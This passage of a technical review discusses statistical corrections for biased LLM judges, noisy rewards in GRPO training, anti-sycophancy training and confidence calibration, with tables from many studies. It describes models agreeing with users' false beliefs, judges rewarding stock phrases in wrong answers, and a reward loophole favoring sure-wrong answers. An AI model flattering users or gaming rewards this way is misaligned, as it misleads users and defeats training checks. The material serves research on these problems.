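Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its variance because it still works when the human-labeled answers are easier or harder than the test answers. Suppose the human-labeled answers in the example are only 50% right, while the test answers are 70% right. The judge scores the first set 5 points too high and the second 5 points too low. Plain PPI subtracts 5 points when it should add 5, so it estimates 60%, which is further from the truth than the judge's raw 65%. PPI++ gives about 55% because it puts more weight on the human average. Rogan–Gladen still gives 70%, as long as q0 and q1 are the same in both sets.

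*Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) compares Rogan–Gladen with another correction that relies on the two sets being alike. The other correction has the lower mean squared error when the sets differ only slightly, but Rogan–Gladen does better once the difference passes a threshold that depends on the error rates and the sample size.

Rogan–Gladen also fails when the judge's error rates differ between models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with q0 + q1 − 1 at about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with a single set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind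 (95% interval 19 to 49). The correction made the bias worse, so even the first premise of the hypothesis failed here. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

Fiedler also notes that the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner showed in 2003 that Rogan–Gladen can have a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected estimate.

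### The right average with different errors

A correction can fix the average score and still leave large errors in individual scores. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a straight-line correction with a flexible curve from a neural network, each fitted to 100 or 1,500 labeled examples. Morandi simulated the judge by taking GPT-4's scores on a scale of 1 to 5 as the truth, then lowering and distorting them and adding noise. The table shows results on 200 new answers.

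| Correction | Examples | Error in the average | Average absolute error per answer | Correlation with the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.035 | 0.356 | 0.896 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.041 | 0.359 | 0.896 |
| Curve | 100 | 0.076 | 0.340 | 0.917 |
| Curve | 1,500 | 0.039 | 0.320 | 0.922 |

All four corrections bring the average score to within 0.08 of the true average, so the average alone barely distinguishes them. A rule that gave every answer the average score would also get the average right, but it couldn't tell good answers from bad. The curve with 1,500 examples has the smallest error per answer. The curve with 100 examples has smaller errors than the straight line on individual answers but reproduces the overall distribution of scores less well.

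The corrections also halve the typical error per answer, rather than replacing bias with variance. The straight line predicts the true score from the judge's score, and with 100 examples it multiplies the judge's score by 0.86. This reduces the variance of the judge's noise by about a quarter, whereas Rogan–Gladen's division increases it. The drawback is that very good and very bad answers get scores closer to the middle.

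Real judges often compare two answers instead of scoring one, and comparisons may not contain enough information to correct a bias. If longer answers keep winning, the judge may favor length, or the longer answers may be better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that no number of comparisons can distinguish these explanations when each answer has a fixed length and an unknown quality. The usual method distinguishes them by assuming that length and quality are unrelated.

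Xu and colleagues tested this method on sets of 30 answers, built so that quality and wordiness were unrelated. For five cheap judges that favored wordy answers, correction raised the share of the true top five that they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 50% to 82%. But for a simulated judge with no bias, correction lowered the share from 86% to 79%, probably because the method estimated a bias that wasn't there. In a small set, quality and wordiness can be correlated by chance, and the method then treats some real quality as bias. When better answers really are longer, it does this systematically. Depending on the setting, correction began to hurt at correlations between quality and wordiness of 0.22 to 0.60.

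Better data can solve the problem. A developer can measure the judge's preference for length directly by showing it the same content in short and long versions. With ten or more trusted labels, the developer can also check whether a correction helps a particular judge on a particular task.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge's confidence for many biases at once. It adjusts the judge's stated probability that people will prefer the first answer until it matches how often they actually do within many groups, such as pairs in which one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. In the standard version of this procedure, each substantial adjustment reduces squared prediction error. On five sets of human preferences, the method lowered group-level bias and improved the judge's predictions.

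### Noisy rewards in training

When verdicts serve as rewards, r is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Let ρ⁺ be the chance of accepting a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance of rejecting a right one. The average reward is then ρ⁺ for wrong answers and 1 − ρ⁻ for right ones. Subtracting ρ⁺ and dividing by the gap between these averages gives

corrected reward = (r − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻),

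which averages 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. This is Rogan–Gladen applied to a single verdict, since ρ⁺ = 1 − q0 and ρ⁻ = 1 − q1. It multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)².

With the judge from the example, the corrected reward is 1.4 for an accepted answer and −0.6 for a rejected one. For a right answer, the raw reward has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, which gives a total error of 0.20. The corrected reward has no bias but a variance of 0.64. For a wrong answer, correction raises total error from 0.30 to 0.84. Correction therefore roughly triples the total error of a single reward. It reduces error only when rewards are averaged over more than 12 independent verdicts on right answers, or more than seven on wrong ones.

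*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) tested this correction in training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. A variant called Dr.GRPO skips the division.

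The researchers set aside 20% of the training data and corrupted half of the correct answers in it. They measured how often a reward model rejected right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones, then used those two error rates to correct its rewards on the remaining data. The table shows the share of GSM8K math problems and APPS programming problems that the trained models solved, according to accurate checks.

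| Task | Model trained with Dr.GRPO | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Math | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Math | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 63.98% | 68.50% |
| Math | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Code | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| Code | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 8.55% | 8.68% |

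Accuracy rose in all six cases, by up to 6.7 points in math and 1.5 in code. It also rose in all 16 further Dr.GRPO comparisons in which the researchers flipped correct rewards at random. Total error on right-or-wrong answers is 1 minus accuracy, so it fell every time, even though the individual rewards became noisier.

It is less clear that removing bias caused the gains. Dr.GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the correction's subtraction of ρ⁺ cancels out and only its division remains. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, so signal and noise grow equally. For AceMath-7B-RM, with ρ⁺ = 0.020 and ρ⁻ = 0.392, the constant is 1.7. This shifts the balance between the reward and the penalty β for moving away from the starting model just as cutting β by 41% would. Training on uncorrected rewards with a lower β would be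 a useful control.

A theoretical disagreement supports this explanation. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed GRPO without the penalty and found that noisy rewards only slow training as long as 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is positive. The model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with perfect rewards. If the quantity is negative, training makes the model worse. El Mansouri and colleagues included the penalty and found that noise lowers the final accuracy, because the same penalty has more effect when the reward signal is weaker. Multiplying the advantages restores the balance, but it can overshoot. With light artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.04% after correction, compared with 65.69% when trained on perfect rewards. Removing bias can't explain why the corrected model did better than the one trained on perfect rewards, but a weaker penalty could.

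Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any constant factor. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore subtracted the variance due to reward errors and divided by an estimate of the true standard deviation. This raised Qwen3-0.6B's math accuracy from 76.47% to 79.12% with one reward model and from 72.37% to 75.18% with the other. Correcting the rewards without changing the divisor gave 72.82% and 73.13%. By the researchers' argument, that version should train exactly like the uncorrected one, so the 3.65-point drop with the first reward model probably reflects variation between training runs. Several of the gains in the table are smaller than this drop, and the main evidence for them is that they are consistently in the same direction.

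The correction also assumes that the reward model's mistakes are random. El Mansouri and colleagues mention automated judges that accept wrong answers containing phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step." Correcting with a single pair of error rates can't fix this, because an accepted wrong answer still gets a higher reward than a rejected right one. Averaging doesn't help either if the judge accepts answers with the phrase every time. A reward model that favors agreement with the user has the same flaw.

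## What corrections for sycophancy do to other answers

A reward model that gives higher scores to agreement teaches the language model to agree with users. Developers can counter this by penalizing agreement or by training the model to keep its answer when a user objects. But users are sometimes right, and a model trained this way may also reject valid corrections.

### What a correction penalizes

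As the first section described, Shapira and colleagues prove that light training increases agreement with false beliefs if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward. They also give an exact result for any amount of training. In their idealized setting, training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty on moving away from the starting model, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When β is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if answers that correct the false belief earn more on average.

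To test how often agreeing answers earn higher rewards, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, so the same feedback can make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

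Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

β × ln(A/C),

where A is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers and C is the same average over its correcting answers. If A is smaller than C, no penalty is needed. This correction only returns agreement to its starting rate, and the researchers have not tested it in training.

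To apply the penalty, developers must also know which beliefs are false. Suppose half of users' claims are true, and the starting model agrees with 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Every answer that agrees with the user earns one point more than one that corrects them, and β is 1. The table shows what happens if developers penalize agreement whether or not the user is right.

| Penalty | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims | Accuracy |
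|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 92% | 69% |
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 14% | 60% | 73% |

A developer who tested only false claims would choose the largest penalty, although the middle one gives more right answers.

### Bare pressure and real evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured two rates. A model first answers a question. If the answer is right, the user names a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?" The yielding rate is the share of right answers that the model abandons. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right one, and the updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Another version of the test presents the same note as the user's own opinion.

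The researchers tested four open models on four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (obscure facts), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems). Before any correction, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B changed 50% to 74% of their right answers under pressure, averaged over the datasets, while Qwen3-8B changed only 17%. The models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given the reference note, and fewer when the note came from the user.

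The researchers then trained each model with DPO in three ways. Anti-pressure training used examples in which the model should keep a correct answer, updating training used examples in which it should accept evidence, and joint training used both. The table shows some of the results as changes in percentage points. The last column shows accuracy on the original question, with no follow-up.

| Model and dataset | Training | Yielding | Updating on a note | Updating on the user's note | Accuracy |
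|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, EX-FEVER | Anti-pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3.1, EX-FEVER | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 | +2.6 |
| Llama-3.1, AQuA | Anti-pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.1, AQuA | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.1, PopQA | Anti-pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 | +7.8 |
| Llama-3.1, PopQA | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
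| Gemma-3, PopQA | Anti-pressure | −41.6 | −3.4 | −15.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3, PopQA | Joint | −18.4 | +3.9 | +14.8 | −0.1 |

Anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, at least one updating rate fell. The exceptions were Llama-3.1 on PopQA, Llama-3.2 on TruthfulQA and Gemma-3 on AQuA, although Gemma-3's accuracy on AQuA dropped by 8.5 points. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3, which yielded more often on every dataset after the training. Updating training could also increase yielding. On AQuA, it made Llama-3.1 accept the note 15.0 points more often but yield to pressure 11.7 points more often.

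One possible explanation for the EX-FEVER result is that every anti-pressure example rewards the model for keeping its answer, so a model that never changed its answer would fit the training data perfectly. Joint training rules out this shortcut. It reduced yielding and improved both updating rates in nine of the 16 combinations, including Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, where most of the reduction in yielding remained.

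Ma and colleagues classed the other seven as trade-offs, but under their rule any decline qualifies, however small. Gemma-3 on EX-FEVER is one of the seven because updating on a note fell by 0.5 points, even though yielding fell by 15.4 points and updating on the user's note rose by 4.9. These results show that a careless correction can do serious damage, but not that the damage is unavoidable.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone gave similar results. At least one updating rate fell in nine of the 13 cases where anti-pressure training reduced yielding, and joint training produced a trade-off in six of 16 cases. Llama-3.1's accuracy on EX-FEVER also fell by 14 points after anti-pressure fine-tuning.

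The researchers also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it answers and needs no training. Of 36 settings tested on TruthfulQA, five improved both updating rates without increasing yielding. Adjusting the steering directions so that they no longer overlapped raised the number to ten. But the test had only 120 questions, and for Llama-3.1 the best setting prevented five cases of yielding and added three corrections with the note and one with the user's version. Trying many settings and reporting the best could produce gains of this size by chance.

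### How stable errors can look like scatter

Ma and colleagues used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Repeating a question would normally give the same answer, so the side effects they found are not sampling variance. The correction replaced a bias in one kind of case with a bias in another, and the errors look scattered only when someone pools the two kinds.

Suppose a model has 200 conversations. In 100, the user pushes back on a right answer without giving evidence, and in the other 100, the user gives good evidence against a wrong answer. Each wrongly changed answer scores +1, each wrongly kept answer scores −1, and everything else scores 0.

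| Measurement | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers wrongly changed | 40 | 20 |
| Answers wrongly kept | 0 | 20 |
| Average error | 0.20 | 0 |
| Squared bias | 0.04 | 0 |
| Variance across conversations | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.20 |

This matches the original claim exactly. Bias disappears, variance rises by the same amount as squared bias falls, and the model still makes 40 mistakes. Yet nothing in the example is random, so neither resampling the answers nor taking a majority vote would help. (If another training run ignored evidence in different conversations, those errors would be pattern noise.)

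We can apply the same scoring to Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER. On a separate part of the dataset, the uncorrected model gave way to pressure 91.2% of the time and updated on evidence 79.9% of the time. If the reported changes apply to those rates, and the two kinds of conversation are equally common, the average error moves from +0.36 to −0.08, but the share of wrong final answers rises from 56% to 66% because the added variance outweighs the reduction in bias.

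Total error would stay the same only if about 62% of the conversations involved pressure alone and 38% involved evidence. The correction reduces total error if the share involving pressure alone is higher than that, and increases it if the share is lower. For Llama-3.1 on PopQA, both kinds of conversation improved, so total error falls whatever the mix. These calculations leave out other situations, such as a user who objects to a wrong answer without giving a reason. Ma and colleagues always supplied evidence for the right answer, so their test also doesn't measure whether a model rejects misleading evidence.

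### Why resisting pressure can weaken updating

To find a cause, Ma and colleagues ranked the models' neurons by how much each contributed to yielding and to updating, and found that 38% to 90% of the top 50 were the same in both rankings. The average changes in activation caused by pressure and by evidence also pointed in similar directions. However, they measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so some of the similarity may come from the presence of a follow-up. Comparing against a neutral second message would have tested this.

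Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, provide stronger evidence of a shared cause. They took questions that four commercial models answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. This suggests that the models adopted the user's claim more because they gave it too much weight as evidence than because they were seeking approval.

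The researchers then compared how often each model followed a user and how often it followed a credible source. Half of the suggestions were right answers to questions that the model had initially got wrong. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the credible source 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A test of sycophancy alone would make Opus 5 look much better, but it would not show that Opus 5 also ignored most of the useful corrections.

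Such a comparison could simply reflect how firmly each model holds its first answer. The researchers therefore also tested individual models after instructing them to resist the user or, for open models, steering them. The models then followed both users and credible sources less often, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for commercial models and 0.90 for open ones).

In their most direct test, the researchers collected 512 conversations in which Llama-3.1-8B had given way to a user, estimated which of its billions of weights contributed most to that behavior, and set 1,000 of those weights to zero. They did the same with Qwen2.5-7B. Both models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and performed about as well as before on general tests. But they also became less likely to accept corrections from credible sources, although the researchers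 had used no such sources when choosing the weights.

When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Sycophancy and useful updating therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights but not all, so training may be able to separate them.

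### Rejecting users who are right

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for over-correction more directly in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a user's tentative suggestion of the right answer. The table shows how often each method accepted these suggestions and how accurate it was when users made mistakes.

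| Method | Qwen2.5: accuracy when the user is wrong | Qwen2.5: right suggestions accepted | Mistral: accuracy when the user is wrong | Mistral: right suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 7.5% | 73.3% | 9.3% | 60.9% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 21.6% | 46.7% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 50.2% | 31.4% | 35.9% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% | 42.6% | 64.8% |

A model fine-tuned against sycophancy resisted wrong suggestions better than one prompted to think step by step, but it accepted far fewer right ones. The researchers' own method, SMART, did better on both. It searches many lines of reasoning, exploring more where the model is uncertain, then uses reinforcement learning to reward steps that reduce uncertainty about the right answer. This fits the second section's argument that a correction can avoid the trade-off if it improves the model's use of information.

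The acceptance test left out the uncorrected models, so it can't measure how far fine-tuning lowered acceptance. It also counts agreement as a success even though the user gives no evidence, so a model that agreed with everyone would score 100%. The two measurements are therefore useful only together, and the overall effect on accuracy depends on how often users are right.

### When sycophancy hides another error

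Removing sycophancy can also increase error by exposing a second bias. Suppose a model gives an event a 40% chance. It then learns of evidence that it thinks has a 60% chance of appearing if the event will happen and a 30% chance if it won't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives a new probability of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If the model raises its estimate only to 45%, it is 12 points too low. A user who expects the event might pull the estimate up to 55%, leaving an error of 2 points. Training the model to ignore the user would bring back the 12-point error.

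In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in forecasts of how conversations would end and in judgments about morality and cultural norms. They compared each model's stated probability with the probability Bayes' rule implied from its other estimates. With five samples per question, GPT-4o-mini's typical error fell from 0.251 to 0.156 when the user stated an opinion, and to 0.160 when the opinion came from someone else. Across models, the user's opinion generally reduced error where the model had updated too little and increased it where the model had updated too much. This is partly arithmetic, because raising an estimate that is too low usually reduces its error. And since the benchmark is calculated from the model's own estimates, a lower error means greater consistency but may not mean greater accuracy.

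Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B to give answers closer to its own Bayesian estimates, again taking five samples per question before and after training. Both supervised fine-tuning and a version of DPO significantly lowered mean squared error, with and without a user's opinion. Before training, attributing an opinion to the user instead of a third party shifted the model's answers by an extra 0.350 in log-odds. The extra shift fell to 0.217 with fine-tuning and 0.161 with DPO. This is close to the experiment needed to test the claim. Total error went down, but that doesn't show whether repeated answers became more scattered.

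### Corrections that work only in some contexts

A correction can also fail to carry over from one topic to another. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) retrained the roughly 3% of neurons in one part of each of two Gemma-2 models that best predicted sycophancy. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that matched the user's stated views, where 50% means no overall preference.

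| Topic | Gemma-2-2B before | Gemma-2-2B after | Gemma-2-9B before | Gemma-2-9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

The paper describes the political score as falling, but its figures show a rise in both models. In the smaller model, the correction removed the bias on two topics but created one on a third, where there had been almost none. The average over the three topics still fell from 77% to 60%, so the average alone makes the correction look successful.

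The effect also depended on model size. An existing fine-tuning method that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison cut the smaller model's score on language research from 91% to 49% but left the larger model's at 99%.

Correcting one form of sycophancy also doesn't necessarily reduce another. Beigi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 not to adopt users' errors, then tested whether it kept its right answers when users challenged them. It scored 8.2%, while the uncorrected model had scored 12.4% in their main experiment. SMART transferred better, scoring 31.6%, but training on challenges directly had given 51.6%. In the pruning experiment, removing the weights that supported agreement with false claims did not consistently reduce excessive praise or emotional validation. A developer who corrects sycophancy therefore needs to check each topic and type of follow-up separately, including ones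 that were not a problem before.

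## What corrections for overconfidence and overclaiming do to accuracy and confidence

A correction for overconfidence can leave total error unchanged without adding noise. If training teaches a model to state the same cautious confidence level every time, its average confidence may be exactly right, but users can no longer use that confidence to tell its better answers from its worse ones. To distinguish this from the hypothesized trade-off between bias and variance, we need to divide total error in another way.

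### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose a model states confidence f on a group of questions and gets a share g of them right. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average squared error in that group is (f − g)² + g(1 − g), by the formula for random targets in the first section. Averaging over all the groups, with overall accuracy a, gives

Brier score = average of (f − g)² − average of (g − a)² + a(1 − a).

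The first term is miscalibration. The second is resolution, which is high when the model's confidence separates questions it usually gets right from questions it usually gets wrong. The third is outcome uncertainty, which depends only on accuracy.

For example, a model might state 0.9 confidence on half of its questions and get 80% of them right, and state 0.7 on the rest and get 60% right. On average it is overconfident by 0.1. The table compares three corrections that remove this bias. The noisy correction lowers each stated confidence by 0.1, then adds or subtracts another 0.1 at random. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

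| Stated confidence | Variance of reports | Miscalibration | Resolution | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Flattened: always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Shifted: 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Shifted, with noise | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Flattening and noise both leave the Brier score at 0.21, but flattening lowers the variance of the reports to zero, while noise doubles it. Only noise therefore fits the hypothesis that correction raises variance and leaves total error unchanged. A developer who finds that total error has not changed has to check for lost resolution before attributing this to higher variance. Asking the model for its confidence several times would also help, since only the noisy model's answers would vary.

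Many studies report calibration error instead of the Brier score. They sort answers into bins by confidence and average the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push this measure toward zero by always stating its overall accuracy. They also checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models and model families and found no calibration results.

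### Rescaling confidence without retraining

Developers can correct a model's confidence scores without changing the model. They collect its scores on graded answers, fit a curve that converts each score into the chance that the answer is right, and apply the curve to new scores. If the curve always rises, it keeps the answers in the same order, so it can remove miscalibration without losing resolution, but it can't add resolution.

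Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tried this on four open models that write code. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens in its program. They ran each program against a set of tests, fitted an S-shaped curve to 80% of the results, and applied it to the other 20%, repeating this until every program had a corrected score. MBPP+ has 378 introductory Python tasks, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder ones. The last column of the table shows the score from using the model's pass rate as the confidence for every program.

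| Model and test | Pass rate | Brier score before | Brier score after | Always stating the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 46.0% | 0.459 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP+ | 66.1% | 0.300 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 71.2% | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| QwenCoder, MBPP+ | 65.9% | 0.273 | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0.856 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

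On MBPP+, CodeLlama's average confidence was about 0.92 and its pass rate was 0.46, so its squared bias was about 0.21. Removing the bias lowered the Brier score by 0.21, so nothing offset the improvement. This contradicts the hypothesis, which predicts that a rise in variance would offset it.

The corrected scores are still nearly useless for deciding which programs to trust, because they do hardly better than giving every program the same score. The models' confidence had very little resolution even before rescaling, but the large bias had made it look as if calibration alone could fix the Brier score.

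Confidence scores can still rank programs somewhat usefully when their Brier score is close to a constant prediction's. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that 66% of the most confident tenth of CodeLlama's MBPP+ programs passed, compared with 46% overall. Selecting the most confident tenth made no difference for OpenCoder. On BigCodeBench, it lowered the pass rate to zero for both CodeLlama and QwenCoder.

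### Training a model to state its confidence

Retraining can change how a model ranks its answers by confidence, as well as the confidence it states. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, retrained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on examples of well-calibrated confidence. They sampled ten answers to each training question and counted how many matched the most common one. For each level of agreement, they calculated how often the most common answer was right. That share, plus a little random noise, became the confidence the model was trained to state.

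The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini. For the first three tests, the researchers trained the model on other questions from the same set. For the last three, they trained it on a mixture of the first three sets.

| Test | Calibration error before | After | AUC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
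| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On the first three tests, accuracy rose by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Calibration and ranking both improved, so the training did more than flatten the model's confidence. The stated confidence values clustered around 0.85 to 0.95 before training and covered a much wider range afterward. The rise in AUC shows that some of the added variation tracked whether the answers were correct.

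We estimate that total error on GSM8K fell by roughly half or more, if accuracy stayed about the same. Before training, confidence was 0.75 too high on average, so the Brier score was at least 0.75², or 0.56. Since confidence can't exceed 1, accuracy was at most 25%, and outcome uncertainty was at most 0.19. With similar accuracy after training, the Brier score was then at most about 0.23, apart from small effects of binning.

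However, the starting figures overstate the model's usual overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues filtered both the training and test sets, removing many questions on which all ten answers agreed, and the model tended to do better on those questions. This may also explain why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA even though ranking improved, since a model trained on unusually hard questions could be too cautious on easier ones.

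The graded answers were essential for calibration but not for ranking. When the researchers used raw agreement as the target, without converting it into accuracy, calibration error on GSM8K rose from 0.04 to 0.37, while AUC improved slightly from 0.76 to 0.79. The model often repeats its mistakes, so agreement between its answers overstates how likely they are to be right.

### Transfer to other ways of expressing confidence

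Steyvers and colleagues also showed the models two questions at a time and asked which they were more likely to answer correctly. If a model used a single internal estimate of its reliability for both tasks, training it to state better confidence numbers should also improve its comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons did not improve after this training, and training on comparisons didn't improve its stated confidence either.

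Training on both tasks together lowered GPT-4.1-mini's average calibration error on the three unfamiliar tests by a further 0.04 and raised its AUC by 0.03, compared with training on stated confidence alone. Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence improved by similar amounts, but joint training made it slightly worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone. A developer therefore can't assume that correcting one way a model expresses confidence will also correct another.

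### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward confidence directly. Suppose a model's answer has a chance p of being right, and the reward is minus the squared difference between its stated confidence f and the outcome. The expected reward is

−(f − p)² − p(1 − p),

which is highest when f equals p. But if the model also chooses the answer, this reward has a loophole. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, earns as much as an answer that is certainly right with a stated confidence of 1. Training could then make the model perfectly calibrated and useless.

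Adding one point for a right answer removes the incentive to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state zero confidence in it. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. The forecasting model that Turtel and colleagues trained did not need this addition because it could not choose which events to forecast.

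### How other fine-tuning moves confidence

Training a model for another purpose also changes its confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions. Every model's stated confidence rose on all three question sets. On easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's confidence rose from 49% to 90%, while its accuracy stayed at 82%. Because the original model was underconfident, this lowered its calibration error from 33.0 to 8.5 percentage points.

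On MMLU, the same change overcorrected Llama's underconfidence, moving its average confidence from about 16 points below its accuracy to 23 points above it. These shifts are as large as many of the biases developers try to correct, which is why the control group in the third section's experiment matters.

The calibration of the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options got worse in all nine comparisons, while the calibration of stated confidence improved in six. So whether the same training appears to have helped can depend on which measure is used.

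*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines 12 confidence scores based on token probabilities or on agreement between outputs. The researchers fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and math, and measured how well each score ranked outputs by quality, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is random. They call this measure calibration, but in the terms used here it is closer to resolution. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. During training, the measure fell by as much as 0.290 between consecutive passes through the data. It also depended considerably on the number of training examples, which the researchers varied from 100 to 2,000, using three random seeds.

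The nearly even split between improvements and declines may be partly an artifact. In the main results, average token probability and average token entropy have almost equal values with opposite signs, such as 0.626 and −0.638 for one model on question answering. High entropy means low confidence, so if the researchers did not reverse the sign of entropy, the same change would count as an improvement in one score and a decline in the other. The overall split would then be close to half regardless of what fine-tuning did.

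The starting point also matters, because a model that has never been trained on a task may produce text that doesn't attempt it, which makes its confidence hard to interpret. When the baseline was the model after one pass through the data, 110 combinations still got worse by the end of training, but only two of these declines were statistically significant. The results are a good reason to recheck a confidence score after each round of training, but weaker evidence that longer training usually makes it worse.

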